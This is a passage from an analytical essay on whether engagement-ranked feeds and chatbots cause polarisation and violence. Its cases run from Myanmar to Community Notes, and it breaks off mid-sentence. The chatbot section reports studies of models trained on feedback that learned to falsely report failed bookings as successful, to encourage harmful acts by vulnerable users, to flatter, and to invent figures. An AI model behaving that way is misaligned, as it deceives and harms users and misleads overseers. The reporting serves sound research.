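Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018) quotes Marzuki Darusman, chairman of the U.N. mission on Myanmar, as saying in March that social media had played a "determining role" in the crisis. In its final report six months later, the mission called the role "significant". In its longer findings, it had "no doubt" that hate speech, including on Facebook, had made people more receptive to calls for violence. But it wanted independent research on how far Facebook posts had increased the violence, and it regretted that the company had not supplied figures for Myanmar. Another member, Chris Sidoti, later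 told Amnesty International that the mission had no information about how Facebook's algorithms worked.

Facebook also commissioned the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit organisation. BSR spoke with about 60 people and organisations with a stake in Myanmar. It wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". It also warned against overestimating Facebook's link to the violations, because attention to the company might distract from the duties of the government and army. Most of its advice on content was about enforcing existing rules, but it also recommended that Facebook study how hate speech spread in Myanmar, which suggests that the company did not yet understand this well.

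When Facebook (2018) published the assessment, it accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Journalists took this as an admission of guilt. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) disputes that reading and calls the assessment "anodyne".

Amnesty makes the most direct case against the ranking, concluding that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya. It relies on four main pieces of evidence.

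- After a deadly riot in 2014, Facebook released stickers with a message of peace that users could add to hateful posts. An activist who worked on the campaign said that the software counted each sticker as a sign of enjoyment and showed the posts to more people. This fits the way engagement ranking works, but it is one person's account without figures.
- An internal document from November 2020 analyses a video by Wirathu, a monk notorious for his attacks on Muslims. More than 70% of its views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays a recommended video after the previous one ends. These are Facebook's own numbers, but they date from three years after the killings.
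- An aid worker who was in Rakhine in 2017 remembered seeing the most hateful comments first, and thought that angry reactions drew the most engagement. Facebook did begin to give reactions such as the angry face extra weight that year. He could not see how posts would have ranked without it.
- Around 2016 Facebook started to pay publishers in Myanmar for articles according to the clicks and views they received. In 2015 six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook there were legitimate news outlets. In 2017 two were, and in 2018 none. The researcher Victoire Rio told Amnesty that many of the new clickbait sites spread stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques.

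The payments are good evidence that rewards for engagement changed who supplied the news. As with the political parties that complained to Facebook, the effect on authors may have been larger than any direct effect on readers. But ranking and payment acted together here, and nobody has separated their effects.

Facebook introduced its formula for "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, so the formula cannot explain the killings of 2017. But the feed already ranked posts by predicted engagement in 2017, and probably favoured hostile posts to some extent. We can't tell how much, because nobody has published a comparison with a chronological feed like the one Milli and colleagues made for Twitter. Min Aung Hlaing's official page had more than 1.3 million followers by the end of 2017, and a chronological feed would have shown them his posts too.

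The strongest support for Amnesty's broader conclusion, that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm, is therefore the company's neglect of moderation. Activists had warned Meta repeatedly since 2012, but it kept relying on a handful of people who could read the language. Ranking probably made matters worse, but there is no estimate of how much.

Myanmar is also a poor fit for pernicious polarisation, because the two sides were so unequal. Muslims made up 4.3% of the population in the 2014 census. The army persecuted a small minority with the approval of much of the majority.

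### Ethiopia and the lawsuit in Kenya

In November 2021, during a war between Ethiopia's government and forces from the northern region of Tigray, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home in Bahir Dar. Facebook users had posted his name and photograph and accused him of helping the rebels. His son, Abrham Meareg, says that he reported the posts and that Facebook failed to act in time.

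In December 2022 the son sued Meta at the High Court in Nairobi, the city where a contractor had moderated posts from the region. The human rights researcher Fisseha Tekle and a Kenyan legal organisation, the Katiba Institute, joined him. They asked for a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims, more moderators, and changes to stop the algorithm from promoting violent posts. Meta objected that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case. The ruling did not decide whether ranking contributed to the professor's death.

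The case is relevant because the claimants object to the ranking itself as well as to poor moderation. At trial they could seek internal data on how many people saw the posts and why. Outsiders have never had such data for Myanmar.

Estimates of the war's death toll run into the hundreds of thousands, with many deaths from hunger and lack of medical care. But the war as a whole is weaker evidence that feeds cause harm, because it grew out of a power struggle between the federal government and Tigray's ruling party. The authorities also cut most phone and internet connections to Tigray for much of the war, so feeds can have had little influence on people there, although they did reach people in the rest of the country and abroad.

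### German towns without internet

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz tested whether Facebook posts cause attacks on refugees. They studied 3,335 incidents against refugees in Germany between 2015 and early 2017, ranging from vandalism to arson and assault. For each week, they counted posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party. They also estimated how many people in each municipality used that page.

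In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in places with more users. This alone doesn't show that the posts caused the attacks, since a crime by a refugee might provoke both, especially in places that were already hostile. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at what happened when Facebook or the local internet stopped working. An outage keeps people from seeing posts without changing the news or what they think of refugees.

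Some made-up numbers show the logic. Suppose there are two groups of towns, one with many users of the page and one with few.

| | Attacks in towns with many users | Attacks in towns with few users |
|---|---|---|
| Week with few posts | 4 | 4 |
| Week with many posts | 8 | 5 |
| Week with many posts, internet down in the first group | 5 | 5 |

In a week with many posts, attacks rise by four in the first group and by one in the second. Facebook might account for the difference of three. If that difference disappears during internet outages, the likely cause is Facebook or something else online. Müller and Schwarz found roughly this pattern, with the link between posts and attacks largely disappearing during outages. In 2018 they told the New York Times that the effect might account for about a tenth of attacks on refugees in Germany.

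This is better evidence of cause and effect than exists for Myanmar or Ethiopia, but it has limits. The researchers could locate only some of the page's users, and outages are fairly rare, which makes the estimates less certain. Most seriously for the case against engagement ranking, an outage removes everything at once, including private messages and the groups where people might organise an attack. Switching to a chronological feed would have left the party page and the posts about refugees in place.

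Germany also had the largest fall in dislike between parties in the survey data on twelve democracies. Attacks on a minority can evidently increase without growing hostility between supporters of the main parties, so a fall in affective polarisation does not guarantee less violence.

### Why voters might forgive rule-breaking

Weakened government concerns partisan hostility more directly. Imagine a voter whose party's candidate promises to ignore court rulings. She dislikes that, but she also fears what the other party would do in office. She will stay with her candidate as long as

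D > C

where D is the damage she expects from a victory for the other side and C is how much the rule-breaking bothers her. If she regards her opponents as merely wrong about taxes, D might be 3 and C might be 5, and she will switch or stay at home. If she comes to see them as a danger to the country, D might rise to 10. She may value the courts as much as before and still vote for the man who defies them.

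The other party's voters make the same calculation, and every broken rule gives them another reason to be afraid. So once a society has passed McCoy's tipping point, fear can keep producing more fear.

In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested whether voters would reject candidates who took undemocratic positions. They showed Americans pairs of invented candidates, some of whom held such positions, such as closing polling stations in areas that support the other party. These candidates lost some support, but Graham and Svolik estimated that only about 3.5% of voters would realistically abandon their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position. Strong partisans were the least willing to do so. In a country where both parties have many safe seats, few politicians would lose office for taking such positions.

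Comparisons between countries also link polarisation to democratic decline. McCoy and Press counted 52 episodes since 1950 in which a democracy reached a pernicious level of polarisation. In half of those episodes, the country's democratic rating later fell. In a study of more than 50 countries, the political scientist Yunus Emre Orhan (2022) found that affective polarisation was associated with democratic decline.

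These associations may also arise because democratic decline produces hostility. A leader who attacks the courts gives his opponents good reason to fear him. In the episodes that McCoy and Press counted, experts scored both the polarisation and the state of democracy, so the two measures may not be independent. An expert who watches a government jail its critics may well rate that society as more divided.

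### When dislike falls and nothing else changes

Experiments can settle, at least for individuals, whether dislike of the other party leads to tolerance of rule-breaking or the other way round. If dislike is the cause, reducing it should make people less tolerant of rule-breaking.

David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood tested whether people's feelings about the other party affect their support for democratic norms in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (2023). In one of their methods, people played a game for money with a partner from the other party, who treated them either generously or badly. The partner's behaviour changed how people felt about the other party as a whole, but it did not detectably change their support for democratic norms or for cooperation between the parties in Congress, or their willingness to hold their own representatives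 to account.

Jan Voelkel, Robb Willer and colleagues (2023) got a similar result when they tested three other methods, such as correcting mistaken beliefs about opponents, on 8,385 people. All three reduced partisan dislike, but they found no convincing evidence that any reduced support for undemocratic candidates or political violence. Their later, larger study tested 25 short treatments on about 32,000 Americans. Twenty-three reduced dislike of the other party, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and only five reduced support for partisan violence.

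The Prosocial Ranking Challenge fits this pattern, since it slightly reduced affective polarisation but not support for partisan violence. Stray and colleagues write that partisan hostility may weaken support for democratic norms and even lead to violence, but they acknowledge in a note that other researchers find limited evidence for either link.

The experiments do not rule out that polarisation causes harm. They changed feelings modestly and mostly for a short time, in a country where most people already tell researchers that they oppose political violence. Someone may feel a little warmer towards the other party's voters and still dread its leaders, and in the example above only the dread counts towards D. The experiments also measured only the attitudes of ordinary citizens, whereas the comparative studies cover whole societies over many years, including what politicians and judges do.

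Still, they weaken the assumption, which critics of feeds often make, that a wider thermometer gap endangers democracy. If a change of several degrees in the gap doesn't change people's views on democracy, a change of 1.5 degrees is poor evidence that a feed endangers or protects democracy. It would be more useful to measure how threatened people feel and which rules they would let their own side break.

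### Compromise and emergencies

Division can also do harm while every institution formally survives. Laws in many democracies need votes from more than one party, but a politician who makes a deal with a hated opponent risks losing the support of activists and donors, even if most voters would accept the deal. In autumn 2025 much of the American federal government closed for 43 days, then the longest shutdown in the country's history, while the parties argued over health insurance subsidies.

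Partisan dislike among the public may not be the main obstacle to cooperation in Congress, because Broockman and colleagues changed that dislike without changing people's support for such cooperation. Politicians may respond more to the small group that writes most political posts than to the wider public, which would give feeds some influence over legislation.

Responding to an emergency also requires the public's cooperation. Suppose a vaccine stops an epidemic once 80% of people have taken it, and half the population supports each of two parties. If 95% of one party's supporters and 60% of the other's accept the vaccine, coverage is 77.5% and the epidemic continues among both groups.

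Covid-19 showed how political division can affect people's response to a shared danger. James Druckman and colleagues (2021) measured Americans' dislike of the other party in 2019, before the pandemic, and found that it was strongly associated with their later attitudes to the disease and the precautions they took. The association was weaker in places with severe outbreaks, so direct experience of danger may partly override party loyalty. Jacob Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied registered voters in Florida and Ohio and found that, once all adults could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

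These are associations, and dislike is only one explanation for them. Party leaders and television channels gave their supporters different advice, which people might have followed whether or not they disliked the other side. Neither study measured the effect of feeds.

### How much of the harm comes from ranking

In the worst cases, hatred of a group can help make mass murder possible, and a platform that spreads that hatred can be one of the causes. Even a small contribution to such an event may account for many deaths.

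Media can have this effect without ranking content by engagement. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) studied the radio station that urged listeners to kill Tutsi during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. He compared villages that could receive the broadcasts with villages where hills blocked the signal, and estimated that the station was responsible for about a tenth of participation in the killing. Müller and Schwarz suggested a similar share for Facebook's role in attacks on refugees, although the two kinds of violence have little else in common.

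The share of deaths due to ranking could be much smaller than the share due to hateful posts, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that hateful posts caused a tenth of the deaths in Myanmar, and that a chronological feed would have cut exposure to them by about a sixth, as it did for hostile political tweets in the audit of Twitter. If the deaths caused by those posts fell in proportion, ranking would account for about 1.7% of all the deaths, or roughly 170 people out of 10,000. None of these inputs comes from Myanmar, and the calculation leaves out posts that people wrote because ranking rewarded engagement. The true figure could be zero or several times higher.

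Moderators who could read Burmese would probably have made more difference than a new ranking formula, because they could have removed calls for murder and the army's covert pages from every kind of feed. In August 2018 Facebook took down 52 pages, 18 Facebook accounts and one Instagram account, which together had almost 12 million followers, but most of the Rohingya had already left Myanmar.

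## AI-written content and chatbots tuned for engagement

The sixth and last claim is that more capable AI strengthens the rest of the argument. Language models can write new posts, and many people now talk to them instead of scrolling through a feed. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

### What changes when a system writes

A recommender can promote a hateful post only if somebody has written one. In Myanmar, the army reportedly needed hundreds of soldiers to run its fake accounts and pages. A language model can write hateful posts at almost no cost and tailor each one to an individual reader. Engineers can also train it on people's reactions to write more of whatever gets a response.

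An unlimited supply of AI-written posts may matter less than it seems, because readers have long had more posts than they could read. X's software, for example, picks 35 posts to show from a few thousand candidates. Extra supply probably makes more difference where few people write, such as in a small language or about a local dispute. AI-written text is already common. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American news articles.

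Tailoring a message to its reader also seems to add little, at least to its persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with a leading model moved people's opinions by 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. Giving models information about the person added only 0.4 points on average.

Training on reactions could matter more, because it changes what the model writes for everyone.

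### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this kind of training on two small language models, Qwen and Llama. They gave the models news articles and told them to write posts that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

1. The model wrote two posts about the same article.
2. Twenty simulated readers each chose which post to like and gave their reasons. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played all of them from short biographies. Some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
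3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the post that most readers had chosen.
4. In a second version of the method, they also trained it to predict what the readers would say about both posts.

The researchers used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 to compare the trained model with the original. People usually quote the result that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures come from Qwen, trained with the second version of the method. The 7.5% means readers preferred the trained model's post 57.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two models were equally good.

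The 188.6% is a relative increase from a low starting point. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The share fell for Llama. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

| Model and simulated readers | Win rate after training | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
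|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, biographies | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 55.7% | 2.70% | 4.79% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 55.8% | 5.86% | 5.66% |

"Disinformation" here means only that a third language model flagged a post for containing a number that was not in the article. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the post said 80. This measure would miss a lie without a number and would count a correct figure from another source. El and Zou checked 20 posts by hand and agreed with the flags on 18, which is an error rate of one in ten and high for a measure that never rises above 8%.

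Their election task is more relevant to polarisation. The models wrote campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and simulated voters chose between them. Populist language became more common in both models, with both training methods and both kinds of voter. One trained model wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", where the original only called the candidate a defender of the Constitution. But the increases were modest. With the second method and the voters based on biographies, the share of populist statements rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. El and Zou's summary reports a 12.5% relative increase in populism together with a 4.9% gain in votes, but the version of Qwen with that increase gained only 2.4 points.

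The simulated readers had to like one of two posts, whereas real users can scroll past both, argue in the replies or report the author. Real users may also recognise false figures and stop trusting an account that keeps inventing them, which El and Zou accept could reduce the problem. The experiment also did not measure whether the posts changed anyone's opinions or feelings.

El and Zou tested only the sales task on people. Participants compared product descriptions by the trained and original versions of Llama and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to its win rate in the simulation. Simulated approval can therefore predict real approval, but this may not hold for political posts.

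*KARMA* (2026) rewarded language models for text that resembled what Reddit users approve of. All the models, even the version that was never given Reddit posts directly, became less accurate on both factual tests. That version also became less toxic. Training on approval may therefore reduce accuracy without making a model more hostile, although Reddit's users and moderators may discourage hostility more than those of other sites.

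### Feeds of AI-generated video

In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched a similar app called Sora a few days later. Users typed a description, and the software turned it into a clip that others could watch. OpenAI said it was not optimising Sora's feed for time spent and would favour videos likely to inspire people to make their own.

In March 2026, less than six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was closing the app. The closure is weak evidence that people don't want such videos, because generating them is expensive and a company may have better uses for its computers. People still post AI-generated clips on ordinary platforms, which rank them by predicted engagement along with everything else.

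These apps made video cheaper to produce, but people still decided what to make, and software chose among the finished videos. An app that generated each clip for one viewer, based on what held that viewer's attention a minute earlier, would be much closer to what El and Zou simulated.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Companies can train chatbots on signals similar to those used to rank posts. ChatGPT's users, for example, can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, and training can make the kinds of answers they like more common.

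In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Llama on ratings from simulated users. In political conversations, the model inferred the user's opinion from the question and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was. It also learned to tell users that a flight booking had succeeded when the booking had failed, because they couldn't see the error.

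In simulated therapy sessions, some users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave the chatbot good ratings when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users behaved this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them. Such behaviour is hard to catch. If it occurs in 2% of conversations, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 36% chance of seeing none of it (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

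Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. They had designed the vulnerable users to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to find such users, but not how many there are. The political conversations ended after one answer. The chatbot was exploiting opinions that users already had, which doesn't require the longer horizon that gives software an incentive to shift preferences.

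A milder version of this happened with a real product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy.

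Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it in A/B tests. As with feeds, a test of what users liked in the short term favoured a version that the company soon regretted.

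ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said there that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should reduce flattery that people come to resent, but a system trained on long-term satisfaction could also score higher by changing what satisfies its users.

The episode shows that a company can notice and correct such a problem within days, at least when the problem is obvious. A chatbot that was slightly too agreeable about politics would attract fewer complaints.

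### Does agreement harden political views?

Chatbots take the user's side more often than people do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility in a personal quarrel and to repair the relationship. Personal quarrels differ from political disagreements, but both involve people becoming surer that they are right.

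*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought they were unbiased. These chatbots' one-sided choice of facts explained the effect on views, and their praise explained why people enjoyed them.

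Those chatbots were unusually agreeable, however. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in that research. In their own experiment, they gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as dividing money, forecasting share prices or judging a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the task with a chatbot before deciding, while a comparison group used none.

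The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a much more sycophantic version, which brought people together less but did not leave them significantly further apart than having no chatbot did.

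A sycophantic chatbot can still bring people's views closer together. Suppose two people have views of 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale, and each moves a third of the way towards the view the chatbot presents.

| Views the chatbot presents | Where the two people end up | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to both | 37 and 63 | 27 |
| 40 and 60 | 33 and 67 | 33 |
| 30 and 70 | 30 and 70 | 40 |
| 15 and 85 | 25 and 75 | 50 |

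In the second row, the chatbot leans towards each user's view and the gap still shrinks. The gap grows only when the chatbot presents a view more extreme than the user's own, which could happen if it mentions only facts that support one side. The example leaves out how certain users are, and a chatbot that agrees with them could make them more certain without changing their positions.

Conlon and Schwardmann found little sign that the market is pushing companies towards more flattery. Users found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and 102 other models showed no trend towards greater sycophancy. People could still prefer sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, if most people want some agreement and current models already provide about as much as they want. But few of the study's 30 tasks involved party loyalty, and each conversation was short. Nobody has yet shown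 how years of conversations with an agreeable chatbot affect someone's politics.

### How much a chatbot can persuade

A company, party or government could also use chatbots to push many users in one direction. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 had the largest average effect, moving opinions by 11.8 points, and was even more persuasive when told to rely on information. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

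The models persuaded mostly by offering a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used more than 56,000 conversations with people to train a model to predict how each reply would change a person's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama on people's opinions from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of a much larger model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is better evidence than *Moloch's Bargain* that training on reactions can reduce accuracy, because the reactions came from real people. However,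 the goal was persuasion, not engagement.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI models against elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on people's actions as well as their views.

In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and paid 3,160 Americans to use it. With some participants, the assistant argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

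After eight weeks, these participants moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. Another group used a normal assistant for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved them 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the estimated shifts would have been 1 percentage point for the first group, which was not statistically significant, and 21 points for the second.

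After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive assistant had seen basic income mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, which raised the share to 60%. Even if the whole effect came from the people who saw basic income mentioned, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations per person, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks are evidently much less persuasive than a discussion devoted to the subject.

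One percentage point of 1.2 billion users would still be 12 million people. But to get an effect of that size, a company would have to push all 1.2 billion in the same direction on one issue without anyone exposing it. The experiment also measured views on a policy with supporters in both parties, not dislike of the other side.

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, took a similar view of the real-world evidence. It concluded that in experiments AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing, but that manipulation with AI had been documented and was not yet widespread. It said this could change as models improve.

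### Chatbots that reduce hostility and false belief

Persuasive chatbots can also correct mistaken beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction in belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories.

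Chatbots can reduce partisan dislike too. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American partisans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The table compares the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties after these conversations, using a chatbot that agreed with them and claimed to share their party as the baseline.

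| Chatbot | Difference in the gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points | Warmer towards the other party |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points | Cooler towards own party |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 points | Warmer towards the other party |

The average gap beforehand was 47.5 points, so the largest difference is about 11% of that. The result for a disagreeing opponent disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. They had also told the chatbot to stay civil, and real opponents often aren't. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so some of the difference may come from agreeable allies making people more partisan.

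None of the effects on the gap remained a month later. People were also less satisfied with the conversations that challenged their expectations. A company that trained a chatbot on user satisfaction would therefore tend to train it not to challenge users' expectations.

### Private realities or the same answers

People who worry about chatbots' effect on society disagree about whether chatbots will drive people's beliefs apart or make them too similar. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) describes a possible future in which society breaks up into countless bubbles, each containing one person and an AI, with its own standards for what counts as true. The paper draws on clinical cases in which chatbots validated and built on people's delusions. Its argument is theoretical and the cases are extreme, so it is hard to tell how far ordinary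 users might move toward such bubbles.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, are concerned about the opposite. They review evidence that models from different companies give increasingly similar answers, mainly because of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One study they cite found that 27 models produced a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. People who use these models also tend to write more alike, and their writing may become training data for later models.

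Marchal and colleagues list both dangers, which could occur together. A chatbot may give two people nearly the same facts about a new tax while telling each that they were right in last night's argument with their family. So far there is more evidence for convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann found it in people's decisions, whereas the main experiments that found more extreme views used chatbots designed to be unusually agreeable.

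Neither outcome quite matches the division that critics of feeds describe. Pernicious polarisation requires two large camps, and a society of private bubbles might have none, though it could still struggle to agree on basic facts in an emergency. If chatbots instead gave everyone similar answers, they might reduce partisan disagreement, but the few companies that train them would have great influence over what people believe.

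In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed because the remarks were out of place. A mistake shared by all the main models would be harder to detect, because checking one chatbot against another would give the same wrong answer.

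## Ranking feeds for something other than engagement

What a feed shows depends on the goal its engineers set, and they can replace predicted engagement with another goal or combine the two. The main options are to favour recent posts, show users more of what they say they want, penalise hostile posts, and promote posts approved by people who usually disagree with each other.

### What each alternative rewards

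A chronological feed needs only a list of followed accounts and the time of each post. It puts the newest posts first, so people can game it by posting more often. It also still shows any hostile posts from the accounts a user follows, and switching people to it in experiments did not detectably change how they felt about the other party.

To rank by surveyed preferences, a platform asks users questions such as whether they wanted to see a post. Few people will answer many surveys, so the platform trains a model on the answers it has and ranks posts by the answers the model predicts. Activists would find this hard to manipulate if the platform picked respondents at random. The bigger problem is that people may ask for divisive posts. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, ranking by stated preferences left attacks on the reader's opponents about as common as before.

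A penalty for hostility keeps the engagement score and subtracts something from it:

score = predicted engagement − λ × predicted hostility

A classifier predicts the chance that a post is hostile, and engineers choose λ, the strength of the penalty. Under X's August weights, the attack on a political party in the earlier example scored 0.225 and the local news 0.075. If the classifier puts the chance of hostility at 0.8 for the attack and 0.05 for the news, any λ above 0.2 ranks the news first. But if the attack were rewritten as sarcasm and the classifier's estimate fell to 0.1, λ would have to exceed 3. A penalty that strong would bury many harmless posts to which the classifier assigns even a small chance of hostility.

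Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that people on different sides approve of. One simple version multiplies the approval rates of two camps. A post liked by 60% of each camp scores 0.36, while one liked by 95% of one camp and 10% of the other scores 0.095. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which ranking posts by likes from the opposing party increased contact between the parties without making it more toxic.

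A feed that rewarded only broad approval might fill up with apolitical posts, such as pictures of puppies. In their bridging ranker for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues therefore replaced political and social posts only with other posts on those subjects. A language model predicted each party's approval, so there were no votes to rig. But its predictions may reflect stereotypes of either party, and people could learn to write posts that it scores highly.

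### How Community Notes finds agreement

The largest working example of bridging is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm uses these ratings to decide which notes everyone sees, but it doesn't rank the posts themselves. Meta has adopted X's algorithm, and TikTok and Google have similar systems.

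Until February 2022, X used a majority rule. As Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe it, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said so. Contributors tended to approve of notes by people on their own side, so a large enough camp could publish whatever it liked. X then switched to a method called matrix factorisation, which predicts each rating from a few numbers about the rater and the note:

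predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The other symbols are:

- μ, a baseline for all ratings
- iᵤ, the rater's intercept, which is high for people who call most notes helpful
- iₙ, the note's intercept, which decides whether X publishes it
- fᵤ and fₙ, the viewpoints of the rater and the note, as positions on a single scale

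The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoint numbers is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software estimates all the numbers together, choosing the values that best reproduce people's ratings, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. In practice the scale lines up closely with political ideology, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

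*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers and X staff, compares the calculation for one note to drawing a line through points on a graph. Each point is a rater, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis and rating on the vertical. If only one camp likes the note, the line slopes, and the slope is the note's viewpoint. The intercept is the height of the line in the middle, between the camps, after subtracting the baseline and each rater's usual generosity. A steep line can pass through high ratings at one end and still be low in the middle. To raise its intercept, a note needs approval that the raters' viewpoints can't explain.

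Suppose 90 raters have viewpoint −1 and 10 have viewpoint +1. The baseline is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and each answers either "helpful" or "not helpful."

| | Helpful, camp of 90 | Helpful, camp of 10 | Helpful, all raters | Note's viewpoint | Note's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.60 |
| Note B | 100% | 0% | 90% | −0.5 | 0.30 |

For note B, the model has to predict 1 for the large camp and 0 for the small one:

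0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 1

0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 0

Adding the two equations gives 0.4 + 2iₙ = 1, so the intercept is 0.30. It would still be 0.30 if the large camp had 9,000 members. X publishes a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. The majority rule would have published note B and rejected note A, but the bridging rule does the opposite.

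### Why good notes get stuck

X deliberately pulls every intercept towards zero, so that a note can't pass on the strength of a few lucky ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this has the same effect as giving each note about nine extra ratings of no value. If a note has k ratings, their average, after adjusting for the baseline, generosity and viewpoint, has to reach

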